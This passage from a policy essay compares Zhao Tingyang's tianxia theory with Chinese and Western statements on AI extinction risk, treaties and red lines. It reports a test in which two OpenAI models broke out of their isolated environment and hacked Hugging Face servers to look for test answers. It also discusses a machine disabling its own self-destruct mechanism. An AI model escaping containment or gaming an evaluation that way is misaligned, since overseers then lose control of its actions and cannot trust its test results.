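Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Zhao thinks this standard is too weak, because one party can take all the gains and leave the others where they were. He proposes a "Confucian improvement", named after Confucius's saying that whoever wants to establish himself should help others to establish themselves. Under this rule, one party's position improves if and only if everyone else's necessarily improves too.

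The table applies both standards to two states that start with 10 points of welfare each. The figures are invented.

| What happens | State A | State B | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A builds a medical AI and keeps it | 14 | 10 | Yes | No |
| A and B each build one, separately | 13 | 13 | Yes | No |
| A supplies the model and B the patient records, and neither is any use alone | 13 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
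| The same, but A keeps most of the benefit | 19 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| A steals B's records | 14 | 8 | No | No |

The second and third cases have the same numbers but different results, because the gains are linked only when the states pool the model and the records. Each state then needs the other's gain to get its own, whereas states that build separately would each gain without the other. Zhao also says his rule amounts to a Pareto improvement for everyone at once. The separate projects would pass under that looser wording, but the table uses the stricter one because he repeatedly insists that the gains must be linked.

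The rule has little to do with equality, since A can keep most of the benefit. Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University of Berlin, objected that a strong party could dominate a weak one for a long time while both kept gaining a little. Pfannkuche added that even slavery leaves room for Pareto improvements. Zhao conceded that his rule wouldn't produce a perfectly just or equal society, but thought it still did better than its rivals. He also warned that too much enthusiasm for equality could exhaust a civilisation.

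A government that cared only about survival would have no reason to object to A's private medical AI, which hurts nobody. Zhao nevertheless tries to derive his rule from something very like the wish to survive. When the legal scholar Luise Müller asked him what makes terms of cooperation fair, he answered that to exist is to want to go on existing, that human beings can exist only among others, and that anyone who wants to last among others must put mutual safety first. From these thin premises he concludes that the improvement rule is necessary, which doesn't follow. Mutual safety requires A not to attack or endanger B, but it doesn't require B to gain something whenever A invents something.

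Zhao could argue that a state left behind grows resentful and becomes a danger to the others, but he would need evidence for that, just as the cabinet needs evidence for its similar claim about development and security. He admitted to Müller that his argument was purely theoretical and that no practical strategy followed from it.

Survival does fit the strict rule exactly. If a machine is about to kill everybody, A survives only if someone stops it, and then B survives too.

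### The argument about AI

Zhao set out his views on AI in a long essay in 2018. Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of his newsletter of translations, introduced it to English readers and compared Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known. The essay discusses some nearer worries, namely self-driving cars, unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. But Zhao regards superintelligence as a threat to human existence, and he returned to it in a short Chinese book of 2022, which Zhou, in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, reviewed for English readers. One can reconstruct the argument in seven steps:

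1. Present AI is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows its rules one step at a time. It has no self and can't reflect on what it is, so the great danger lies elsewhere.
2. A later AI might become conscious of itself and have free will. It might also invent a language as powerful as human language, in which it could reinterpret and rebuild every program, including its own.
3. Such a machine could change its own programs and the rules of society to suit its needs. It might compete with people for energy. Human existence would then be in danger.
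4. People should therefore secure certain conditions in advance. They need practically boundless energy, so that there is nothing to fight over, and a built-in mechanism that destroys any system that tries to modify its own programming.
5. The mechanism protects humanity only if everyone who could build such a machine installs it, and companies in search of profit or governments in search of power have reasons not to.
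6. No existing institution can compel all of them, since the United Nations has no power above that of states.
7. Only a tianxia system can manage the risk, because only a world authority can control capital and power and forbid dangerous work everywhere.

The first four steps and the last one come from Ding's summary and Zhou's review. The sixth comes from what Zhao says elsewhere about the United Nations. The fifth is a guess at what connects the self-destruct mechanism to world politics, a connection the argument needs.

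The second step is stronger than the argument requires. A machine without consciousness could still kill people if it pursued a badly chosen goal skillfully enough, so AI could become dangerous before it had anything Zhao would call a self.

A remark Zhao made in Berlin helps explain why he wants to be able to destroy the machine instead of relying on it to coexist with us. Gosepath had asked about rulers too strong to need anyone's cooperation. Zhao agreed that this was a danger, mentioned the ruthless aliens in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, and said that morality exists only in societies where everyone is weak. He didn't apply this to AI, but it applies very well, because the imitation test restrains players who fear retaliation, and a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from us. By 2024 he was asking whether humans and AI could develop a shared standpoint that belonged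 to neither side alone, though he offered no answer.

Zhao's own description of the machine raises a problem for the self-destruct mechanism. If the machine can reinterpret every program, it may be able to reinterpret the one that is supposed to destroy it. Engineers would have to put the mechanism somewhere the machine couldn't reach before they knew what it could reach. The owner would also have a strong reason to disconnect a mechanism that sometimes destroyed a very expensive system by mistake. That makes the fifth step more plausible, since someone would have to check that the mechanism was still connected.

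### Would a treaty do?

The argument's practical demands pass the survival test up to the fifth step. Even the idea of having no outside applies in a limited sense. One laboratory beyond the rule's reach might be enough to kill everybody, so the rule has to cover everyone able to build superintelligence.

The argument becomes thick when it moves from there to a tianxia system. The danger calls for a limit on certain projects, but Zhao proposes a political order. It would have a world constitution, and gains would have to satisfy the improvement rule. Everyone would receive human rights as a kind of advance payment, and people who violated the rights of others would forfeit theirs. In an interview, *Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future* (2024), he added a common currency and a single world tax rate. There may be good reasons to want some of this, but the danger from superintelligence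 is one of them only if nothing less would work.

Suppose the states with enough computing power to build a superintelligence signed a treaty instead. Each would make its companies and government agencies install the self-destruct mechanism. It would also admit foreign inspectors, close any laboratory that refused them, and cut off chip supplies to countries that stayed out. The parties would keep their constitutions and currencies, and would not have to like each other. If they kept the treaty, it would fully meet the survival premise. It would also satisfy the strict improvement rule for survival, since no party could survive without the others.

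Zhao doesn't believe that states keep such agreements when it matters. In *Berlin debates* he describes international politics as a futile game of deterrence, sanctions, intervention, balancing and war that has never resolved a deep conflict. This seems too gloomy. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, sovereign states stopped making nearly all of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and pressured holdouts by restricting trade with them.

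But Zhao could fairly point out that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose again after 2012, and that scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years of cheating, but humanity might not have that long to respond if somebody secretly built a superintelligence. An AI treaty would need much faster and more intrusive inspection than the ozone treaty had, and governments may well refuse it.

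A tianxia system would face the same refusal. Müller asked what would keep its members cooperating, and whether it needed a central power to punish those who didn't. Zhao replied that he distrusted political authority, that altruism was too rare to rely on, and that the masses could be as dangerous as rulers. He said he didn't have the wisdom to supply a practical plan. But a world authority without force could do no more than a treaty against a great power that refused to comply. An authority could acquire force only by conquest or by the great powers agreeing to hand it over, presumably by treaty.

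The theory is also weak on capital, which it must control according to the AI argument. Christian Neuhäuser, another of the Berlin questioners, observed that Zhao attacks the growing power of technology in his book without mentioning companies, and asked where they would fit among families, states and the world. Zhao said he was ashamed to admit he had done little research on them.

Zhao said in the 2024 interview that the conditions for a tianxia system don't yet exist, and that it must wait for further development of AI and new energy sources such as controlled fusion. So the order meant to protect people from advanced AI can't begin until AI is more advanced. It might still arrive in time if useful AI comes well before dangerous AI, but nothing in the theory ensures this.

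If inspectors found a laboratory about to switch on a machine that could kill everyone, a state that wanted only to survive would want someone to have the power to close the laboratory, whatever the host government thought. The survival premise therefore supports a narrow but real loss of sovereignty, which most governments would dislike. It doesn't support the rest of Zhao's world order.

### How tianxia differs from the official doctrine

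Under the 2023 Initiative, suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty. Zhao would let states keep control of their domestic affairs but add a layer of authority above them for global problems. In Berlin, he named AI as one of these problems, along with nuclear weapons, climate change, energy, finance and several others. States, including China, would therefore no longer have final authority over AI.

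The two also disagree about the United Nations. The government wants it at the centre of world affairs, while Zhao thinks a body made up of nations can't look after the world.

In a 2024 interview, Zhao described tianxia as a shared system rather than a community, because a community needs common beliefs and values and a tianxia system has to include people who don't share any. He didn't mention the phrase "community with a shared future", but his distinction brings to mind both that phrase and the official list of common values. He also said in the interview that his theory is political philosophy and has no direct connection with diplomacy.

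China's official language still resembles Zhao's theory in some ways. The cabinet's 2023 white paper puts all the world's states in one big boat, and Zhao puts them on Noah's Ark. Both reject the idea that one civilisation may impose its values on the rest. In *All Under Heaven?*, a commentary for the SOAS China Institute in London, Tang (2025) finds the moral vocabulary of tianxia in many of Xi's speeches and mentions that people sometimes call China's proposals on cyberspace and AI a "digital Tianxia". The resemblance is probably real, since Chinese officials and philosophers draw on the same classics. But Tang cites no official text that would put an authority above the Chinese state, and nearly all of Zhao's theory depends on such an authority.

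An official who says "shared future" does not necessarily endorse tianxia, and it would be a mistake to criticise the 2023 Initiative as a call for world government. On superintelligence, Zhao asks for more than the government does. He would let an outside authority overrule any state, which the Initiative does not provide for.

### Xu Jilin and Bai Tongdong

Xu Jilin, a historian in Shanghai, interprets tianxia differently and is much more worried about Chinese nationalism than Zhao is. In *The New Tianxia*, Xu (2015) recalls that the old idea meant both an ideal civilised order and a map of the world with China's central plains at its core. His new tianxia keeps the openness of the old one but has no centre and no ranking of peoples, and different civilisations arrive at its universal values together. Xu applies this within China too, to the treatment of minorities and the borderlands.

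Xu's version would fit an AI treaty more easily than Zhao's, because it depends on peoples recognising one another as equals and needs no authority above them. But if treaties are too weak to stop a superintelligence, Xu's version offers little to strengthen them.

Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University, draws on Confucius and Mencius in *Against Political Equality* (2019) to argue that states should remain and may put their own people first, as long as they don't disregard everyone else. He makes a state's sovereignty depend on whether it treats people humanely, and would let other states intervene in extreme cases when it doesn't. He openly accepts a hierarchy in which civilised states have a higher standing than barbarous ones.

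Someone could use Bai's theory to justify closing a reckless state's AI laboratories. But the justification would be thick, because it depends on judging which states are civilised. A government might well accept inspection for the sake of survival but refuse to let its neighbours judge its humanity. The Chinese government would presumably refuse, since it objects to outsiders judging its political system.

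### Inclusion and rank

The best-known foreign critic of Zhao's theory is the political scientist William Callahan. In a 2008 article, *Chinese Visions of World Order*, he argued that tianxia would bring in a new hegemony rather than end hegemony, restoring the hierarchy of the Chinese empire in the name of including everybody. A review of *All under Heaven* quotes June Teufel Dreyer's blunter description of tianxia as a "Sino-centric hierarchical relationship among unequals".

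Some passages in the 2006 paper support Callahan. Zhao praises a politics that turns enemies into friends and transforms "the bad into the good", which requires someone to decide who is bad. He writes that any nation may come to govern all under heaven, and gives the Mongols and the Manchus as examples, but this still assumes a ruler. He also attributes to Chinese tradition the view that "most people do not really know what is best for them" and that the elite do. He seems to agree, since he writes that a misled democracy leads the masses to choose badly.

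Zhao replies that he has removed the hierarchy. When Gosepath objected that Confucian politics treats citizens as a father treats small children, Zhao agreed that this was a serious fault and said that one purpose of his new version was to remove rank and the dominance of a centre. He told Neuhäuser that nobody could own a tianxia and that the theory might just as well have come from Liechtenstein. In 2024 he called the fear of a China-centred order completely unfounded, saying that tianxia means a world of and for all peoples and that a power that tries to dominate today is likely to destroy itself.

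These replies answer fairly well the charge that Zhao secretly wants China to dominate, but they are less successful against the charge that his system needs someone in charge. Robin Celikates, also at the Free University, asked who would define harmony and the common interest, since people will disagree about both. Zhao replied that the Chinese word *he*, usually translated into English as "harmony", means compatibility, which is a fact about how things can exist together and not one culture's value. But people also disagree about what is compatible with what, so even under Zhao's definition someone would have to decide whether a country's AI programme endangers the others.

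Zhao proposes that the system make decisions through what he calls "smart democracy". The idea goes back to Jizi, an adviser to the early Zhou kings, who suggested counting five votes on any difficult question. The ruler, the ministers and the people each had one vote, as did each of two methods of divination. If both divinations were against a plan, it failed, even when all the humans wanted it. If only one was against, the state could go ahead at home but not abroad. Zhao replaces the divinations with a committee of scientists and a committee of humanities scholars, and of the three human votes he keeps only the people's. The people choose what they want, and the committees decide what is feasible.

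Someone worried about extinction from AI might want a committee of scientists that could veto a popular but reckless project. Such a committee would also create a hierarchy of experts over everyone else. Zhao says that its members would be eminent people free from the control of governments and parties, but he does not say who would pick them. A government that wanted to control the world's AI would have a strong interest in influencing that choice.

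### The history and the ideal

Ge Zhaoguang, a historian of Chinese thought at Fudan, criticises the theory on historical grounds. He argues that the tianxia of Chinese history always had an outside. It separated the centre from the periphery, Chinese from barbarians and superiors from inferiors, and rulers often kept it together by force. MCLC's *Tianxia, imperial ambition or cosmopolitanism* also notes that rulers often won overarching authority through military and political campaigns.

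Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan, raised a related objection with Zhao in person in Berlin. He said that clear records begin only when the Zhou order was already in decline, and that they are full of wars between its member states. In his account, the good period before that lasted 275 years and is too obscure to reconstruct, and the Roman Empire lasted longer and governed better.

Zhao answered that the pattern lasted some 800 years because even the warring states wanted to lead the old system rather than abolish it. It ended in 221 BC, when the first emperor replaced it with a centralised state. But Zhao didn't think much depended on this history. He said that philosophers develop great ideas and historians can find out what happened. He admitted that the concept of tianxia belongs to the Zhou dynasty and that the theory is his own invention.

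That is a good reply to anyone who thinks bad history refutes the theory, since a proposal can be sound even if an earlier system of the same name failed. But it also takes away some evidence that Zhao has used. In the 2006 paper he wrote that a true tianxia has never existed, and then credited the tianxia pattern with long periods of peace under many dynasties, which he contrasted with the failures of the United Nations. If the theory is his own invention, those centuries of peace don't show that it works, and governments have at least tried the United Nations, whatever its failures.

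## The case that Chinese and Western texts share a concern for human survival

In July 2023 Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council that AI risked "causing the extinction of humankind", and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people. He had already signed the best-known Western warning. Both facts come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that campaigns against building superintelligence. If a Chinese scientist and American campaigners can share this fear, perhaps their governments can too.

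### What the Western texts ask for

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the warning that Zeng signed. Its single sentence calls for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, and proposes no treaty, agency or limit. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, also signed it. The warning passes the survival test easily, partly because a government could agree with it without changing its plans.

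The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the United Nations meetings of September 2025, asks for more. Its signatories want governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on things that no AI may do and no one may do with AI, and to enforce the agreement, but they leave it to governments to draw the lines. The dangers they list include engineered pandemics and the loss of human control, but also mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. A state that cared only about survival would not need to worry about the last two, so the Western texts are not all limited to survival either. Researchers in China signed this call too, and *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), cites it among the world's main warnings about AI.

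By 2026 the Western warnings had become largely about speed. More than 1,300 employees of Western AI companies asked the US government to help pace the technology's development. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called their petition "very important" on a visit to Congress. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing. Days earlier his colleague Evan Hubinger had estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Franzen (2026) recounts both warnings, and disagrees with them, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

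The employees' petition appealed to Washington, and Chinese scientists had no part in it. Its demand is also harder to classify than the 2023 statement. Slower development gives people more time to learn how to control what they build, but a government that shared the employees' fear could still refuse to slow down if it expected its rivals to continue.

### The argument for convergence

An AI that escaped control and killed everybody would kill people in China and the United States alike, and neither country could save itself by building it first. Any government that took the danger seriously would therefore want much the same things: tests, warnings, and some way of stopping a system that goes wrong. If this argument is right, we should expect Chinese speakers to reach these demands independently and in their own vocabulary, and there is a good deal of evidence that they have.

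Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Zeng and thanked him for his briefing. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) wanted to keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He asked states to ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur, and that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". He also told leading companies to avoid developing risky technologies that might have serious consequences. This is closer to a call for restraint than anything in the 2023 Initiative, which followed three months later. His request for a stop button suggests that he wanted more than a fairer share of AI.

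Zhang didn't mention extinction, though. He spoke of killing by autonomous machines in the same sentence as risks beyond human control, so he may have been thinking of weapons more than of superintelligence. The stop button came under one of his five principles. Under the others, he defended each country's right to govern AI according to its own national conditions and accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. Near the end he told the Council that its discussion showed how urgent it was to build a community of shared future, but he didn't connect the phrase to any particular danger. At the Bletchley summit that November, China's vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, also asked for both human control of AI and a larger voice for developing countries in the same address, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*.

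With the International Dialogues on AI Safety there is no need to compare one country's text with another's, because Chinese and Western scientists signed the same ones. The Dialogues are a series of meetings that began in England in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who like Bengio has won computing's Turing Award, were among the conveners. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants recalled how scientists and governments had worked together to avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War, and then proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

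- copy or improve itself without human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
- mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

Four of the five Beijing red lines pass the survival test. The fifth, on cyberattacks, is doubtful only because the scientists set its threshold at serious financial loss. By comparison, seven of the 23 demands in the 2023 Initiative pass. The scientists in Beijing did not invoke sovereignty, development or human rights. In Venice that September, the group wrote that losing control of advanced AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and asked states to prepare for emergencies together. A third statement, from Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with alignment and human control.

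These statements are the best evidence that some Chinese and Western people have the same concern. They are weaker evidence about governments, because the organisers chose scientists who already worried about advanced AI, and the scientists' signatures don't bind their governments. Still, some of the signatories have official connections at home. Yao is among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute, along with Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan, as MIRI notes.

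### Zeng in the *People's Daily*

Zeng also made the case in an interview that the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, printed on 9 January 2026. China Daily ran excerpts in English a month later. The interviewer first asked about an October 2025 statement that called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The statement had gathered more than 130,000 signatures by February, according to Yang and colleagues.

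Zeng (2026), in *Superintelligence development*, rejects comparing superintelligence to any earlier tool. A tool with slightly wrong settings does slightly wrong work, but a superintelligence's abilities could turn a slight difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. He doubts that developers can prevent this with their present method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer. He would rather a superintelligence developed its own empathy and altruism. In the Chinese text, he calls failed alignment and loss of control the core risk, a line the English excerpts omit.

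He also wants an effective international institution, and says it is better to "slow down a bit" than to hurry and lead human society into disaster. The disaster is "irreversible and perilous" in the English text and *wanjie bufu* in the Chinese. This old Buddhist expression means ruin from which there is no recovery in ten thousand ages of the world, and it is about as strong as any term Western writers on extinction use.

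Wei Liang and Chen Zhimin explained the shared-future phrase in terms of fairness in the same newspaper that August. In the interview, Zeng recommends the phrase to the world just after warning against the reckless development of superintelligence and just before the sentence about ruin. He doesn't spell out a connection, and he may have included the phrase because contributors to the *People's Daily* usually do. But the editors evidently saw nothing wrong with putting it in an argument about survival.

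### Beginning with standards

In *Governing AI before it governs us* (2026), Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University suggest that cooperation could start with technical safety standards, which they call "the lowest common denominator among states". They point to civil aviation, where common rules keep passengers safe without erasing the differences between countries. They write that China and the United States will go on competing, but that both have an interest in preventing risks that neither could manage alone.

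Aviation is a good precedent for agreement without shared values. In Chicago in 1944, governments agreed on common rules for air travel in a convention whose first article confirms each state's complete sovereignty over its own airspace. The Soviet Union did not attend, and joined the organisation that grew out of the convention only in 1970. The precedent is less reassuring for AI. The world could manage for 26 years with a superpower outside the aviation system, and engineers learned from each crash how to prevent the next, but neither would be possible with an AI that could kill everyone.

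Jia and Wang never mention extinction. They worry about lost jobs, cheap drones, manipulation of the public, and the effect on human thinking when AI constantly mediates it. One of their two example standards is a ban on AI systems making wartime decisions by themselves, which matters for human survival because a machine's mistake could start a great war. The other is compulsory labels on AI-made pictures and videos, which may well be a good idea but aren't necessary for survival. So what Jia and Wang call the lowest common denominator is a set of rules that governments could easily adopt, which isn't quite the same as the rules needed for human survival.

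They also write that the answer "is not to slow innovation". Here they disagree with Zeng, whose interview had appeared fifteen days earlier.

### MIRI's memo and what it leaves out

The plainest statement of the convergence reading is MIRI's memo of July 2026, which collects statements to show that China's government and prominent Chinese figures want "to coordinate on the problem of AI". The memo has twelve entries and shortens most of the quotations. It begins with three excerpts from Xi's speech to the Shanghai conference. The table shows these excerpts, and two of the other official quotations, alongside the surrounding text from their sources.

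| What MIRI quotes | What the speaker or author said around it |
|---|---|
| Xi: states must "forestall loss of control" | AI's development must be "for the positive, for good and for humanity", with precise and effective oversight |
| Xi: "a consensus-based global governance framework" | States should coordinate development strategies, rules and standards so that AI will "better benefit humanity", and should help the Global South |
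| Xi: laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to keep AI under human control | States should also oppose "overstretching the national security concept" |
| Zhang: regulate AI and keep it from becoming a runaway horse | Countries may build their own systems of governance to suit national conditions, and safety is "the bottom line" |
| The 2023 Initiative: discuss a United Nations institution to govern AI | Developing countries should have more voice, equal rules and help in catching up |

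The first cut does no harm. Xi did ask for measures against loss of control, and the missing words don't weaken the request.

The second quotation reads differently in context. MIRI puts the governance framework straight after the sentence about loss of control, so a reader would naturally assume that Xi wanted the framework to prevent it. In the speech, the framework comes earlier and under a different heading. Xi (2026), in *Full text*, describes it as a way of aligning countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards, then discusses training, the digital divide and historical injustice. The framework might cover loss of control, since technical standards can include safety standards, but Xi didn't say that it does.

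MIRI quotes the third passage in full and stops just before the sentence about national security. That sentence may be the most useful one in the speech for anyone planning to negotiate with China. If Xi was thinking of export controls, it indicates what his government would ask for in return.

It would be unfair, however, to call the memo a distortion, because MIRI set out to show that China would talk, and someone making a case may choose the evidence that supports it. Some of the omissions even weaken MIRI's case. It cuts Zhang's statement that safety is the bottom line along with his defence of national conditions. It also leaves out the one sentence in the 2023 Initiative that says AI must always remain under human control, which would have supported its case better than either of the passages it chose.

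The memo has a more serious gap. Seven of its twelve entries cover statements by governments or officials, and none of the seven mentions extinction, existential risk or human survival. The closest is a warning by Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. All the explicit language comes from the entries on scholars, namely Zeng, Yao and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. Yao and Xiao both spoke of "existential risks". In July 2026 a sceptic could therefore say that Chinese scientists feared extinction while Chinese officials talked about control, and that MIRI had put the two side by side and left readers to combine them.

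### The *Qiushi* essay

The sceptic's position became harder to defend on 16 November 2026, when *Qiushi* printed the essay signed Qing Yuan. The first of its three parts lists dangers that cross borders, apparently from least to most serious. It starts with faked recordings of politicians and attacks on water and power systems, then turns to weapons. Armies are deploying machines that fight without crews, commanders have less time to decide, and an algorithm's misjudgment could easily escalate a conflict. International law is poorly suited to such weapons and doesn't settle who would be held responsible for crimes involving them.

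In the next sentence, Qing Yuan writes that, "more alarming still" (in translation), frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint. In the course of an intelligence explosion, AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks may even arise that "threaten human survival". In an intelligence explosion, AI improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at the next. The sentence contains most of the Western argument: systems that resist control, goals that differ from ours, rapid self-improvement, and possibly the end of humanity.

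The next sentence concludes that all these risks cross borders and spread fast, and that no country can contain them alone. Survival is therefore part of the reason to cooperate at all, as we would expect if the convergence argument is right.

Qing Yuan then turns to the gap between rich and poor countries, and after that to values. The essay claims that the developed countries of America and Europe start from the rights of the individual, while developing countries hold that individual rights and the public interest belong together, and care more about the right to develop fairly. This division is very rough, since plenty of people in developing countries care about their individual rights, and European governments also care about the public interest. Qing Yuan uses it to explain why states can't agree on where to put ethical red lines, and the examples are autonomous weapons, deepfakes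 and the use of data, but not loss of control. A defender of convergence could reasonably take this omission to mean that, even for Qing Yuan, the disagreement over individual rights and development doesn't extend to whether a machine should be allowed to wipe us out.

The second part of the essay explains why governance is failing. Talks on a single standard can take years, institutions overlap, and states that accept the same principle write incompatible rules. Qing Yuan writes that rivalry has also damaged trust so badly that the major powers can make little progress on controlling military AI or assessing risks jointly.

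The third part makes recommendations but does not mention the danger to survival again. Qing Yuan repeats Xi's demands about human control and calls for red lines without specifying any. Qing Yuan also recommends long-term dialogues on autonomous weapons, and joint projects that begin in fields of "low sensitivity", such as weather warnings, to build trust.

### How much one sentence weighs

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs, who reports his view, adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also give a weaker sense to Qing Yuan's key term, *zhineng baofa*, which can mean merely a burst of intelligence. Chinese writers on the subject usually use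 *zhineng baozha* for an intelligence explosion. But the stronger sense seems more likely here, because the sentence describes AI escaping its constraints and acquiring its own goals.

Qing Yuan's sentence was new mainly because of where it appeared, since the idea was already present in China. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a 2021 paper in which Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese laboratory, and his co-authors discussed AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. An international report that Zeng helped to lead had also warned of risks to "even human survival". The report was for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). In September 2026 Chinese state media carried the Anthropic researchers' warnings, as a translated *Global Times* report in Cowhig (2026) shows.

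The sentence about survival seems unlikely to have slipped through by accident. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the essay. Its editors cut a quotation from Xi and the closing lines from the introduction but kept the sentence about survival word for word. They published the recommendations separately the same day, so a reader who opened only that second piece would not learn that anyone's survival was at stake.

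The website had already published a commentary on loss of control in July. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), describes how two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test and broke into its servers to look for it. Zhong Yan compares them to a pupil who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary then discusses Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the planet into paperclips, and concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Qing Yuan's "signs" that models are escaping constraint may well refer to the OpenAI incident.

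Zhong Yan also uses the incident against the United States, arguing that American policy follows the market and pays too little attention to safety, and that the break-in is an example of the result. European rules, in Zhong Yan's view, are too strict and hold back innovation. A Chinese article about loss of control can therefore be both a warning and an attack on American policy. The fear can still be sincere, since people often blame a rival for something that really frightens them.

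Not everyone who writes for the Party's theoretical press agrees with Qing Yuan, either. Yang Jianlei (2026) published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What we need more as AI grows stronger") that June in *Hongqi Wengao*, another of the Party's theory magazines. Yang argues that AI is a new instrument of production with no consciousness or judgment of its own, and that panic about machines replacing humans comes from not understanding the technology and could lead to strategic mistakes. This argument misses the point, because a system doesn't have to be conscious to pursue a harmful goal. But its publication shows that five months before Qing Yuan's essay, the Party had no settled line that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

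*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (logogram) explains Sheehan's view that a "world of ideas" helps to inspire and shape Chinese policy, which does not simply come down from Xi. Qing Yuan's sentence shows that existential risk has reached the most official part of that world, where a writer can now state it as a fact about the technology without having it removed. The sentence does not commit a ministry to anything, however. *Qiushi* gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the government rejected American calls for slower development that September.

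The two sides share only some of their goals. Officials, scholars and Western signatories agree that humans should keep control of AI, test it, watch for danger and be able to respond, but they disagree about how fast to develop it. Zeng's view on speed is closer to Amodei's than to Jia and Wang's.

### Agreeing on a part

One could object that this case relies on a few sentences from texts that are mostly about something else, and that an honest reader should consider each text as a whole. Zhang wrote more about fairness than about the stop button, and Qing Yuan devoted half a sentence to human survival.

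How much space a text gives to survival, and how it justifies that concern, matter for finding out what Zhang or Qing Yuan cares about most, but not for finding out what their government could agree to. Two divorcing parents might dispute the house, the savings and the child's school in forty-page letters from their lawyers. If each letter also includes a line saying that the child must have her insulin, they can agree on that right away, even if the father thinks of it as his duty to God. The same applies to the Western texts, since a Chinese official could agree with the Red Lines call about engineered pandemics and pass over its words about human rights.

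Agreement on survival would fail if one side refused to discuss it until other disputes were settled. Whether the Chinese texts set such a condition therefore matters much more than how much space they give to survival. Neither Xi nor Zhang states one. Xi connects human control to his complaint about national security with "in the meantime", which doesn't make the first depend on the second. His government might still insist on such a condition once talks began, but it can't cite these speeches as having announced one.

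Qing Yuan's advice on where to begin comes closer to a condition that governments build trust through weather warnings before they turn to controlling AI. That order would delay the control of AI, and Qing Yuan also complains that the technology moves faster than governments do. Jia and Wang recommend the reverse, starting with technical safety and letting the trust it creates spread to other problems. Which order works is a question about diplomacy, but anyone who believes Qing Yuan's sentence about survival and thinks the danger might be near has a strong reason to prefer Jia and Wang's.

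In the Fudan report, Yang and colleagues raise a different difficulty, observing that nations have often formed alliances under the pressure to survive and that a state may leave once it grows strong enough. They call such an arrangement a negative contract and hope for something better. Their point applies well to alliances against an enemy, because a strong state no longer needs its neighbours' protection. It applies less well to loss of control, because growing stronger doesn't make a state safer from its own AI systems. A government might still leave if its engineers said that they alone knew how to control a superintelligence.

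## The case that the Chinese account rests on sovereignty, development and plural civilisations

Fear of extinction can't be the basis for China's objections to limits on chip sales, its calls for a larger voice for the Global South, or its insistence that each country govern AI in its own way. Officials would still make these demands if engineers proved that no AI could ever escape human control, even though the government would then have no use for Xi's warning about loss of control and *Qiushi* could withdraw its sentence about survival.

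The Chinese account's appeals to sovereignty, development and plural civilisations depend on a view of what states owe one another. States are equals, whatever their size or political system. None may run another's affairs, each has a right to develop, and each may understand the good life through its own civilisation. This is a theory of justice, but it starts from states, whereas most Western theories start from persons.

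Much of the evidence for this case is in the agreement that founded WAICO in July 2026. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, the organisation respects national sovereignty and civilisational diversity, and aims for both an open, non-discriminatory environment for AI development and fewer risks. A year earlier, a commentary by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) called the plan "rooted in inclusion, development and sovereignty". Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) reads the June 2026 white paper on global governance similarly, as an attempt to change how other countries think about sovereignty, development, security and the distribution of authority.

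### Sovereignty and non-interference

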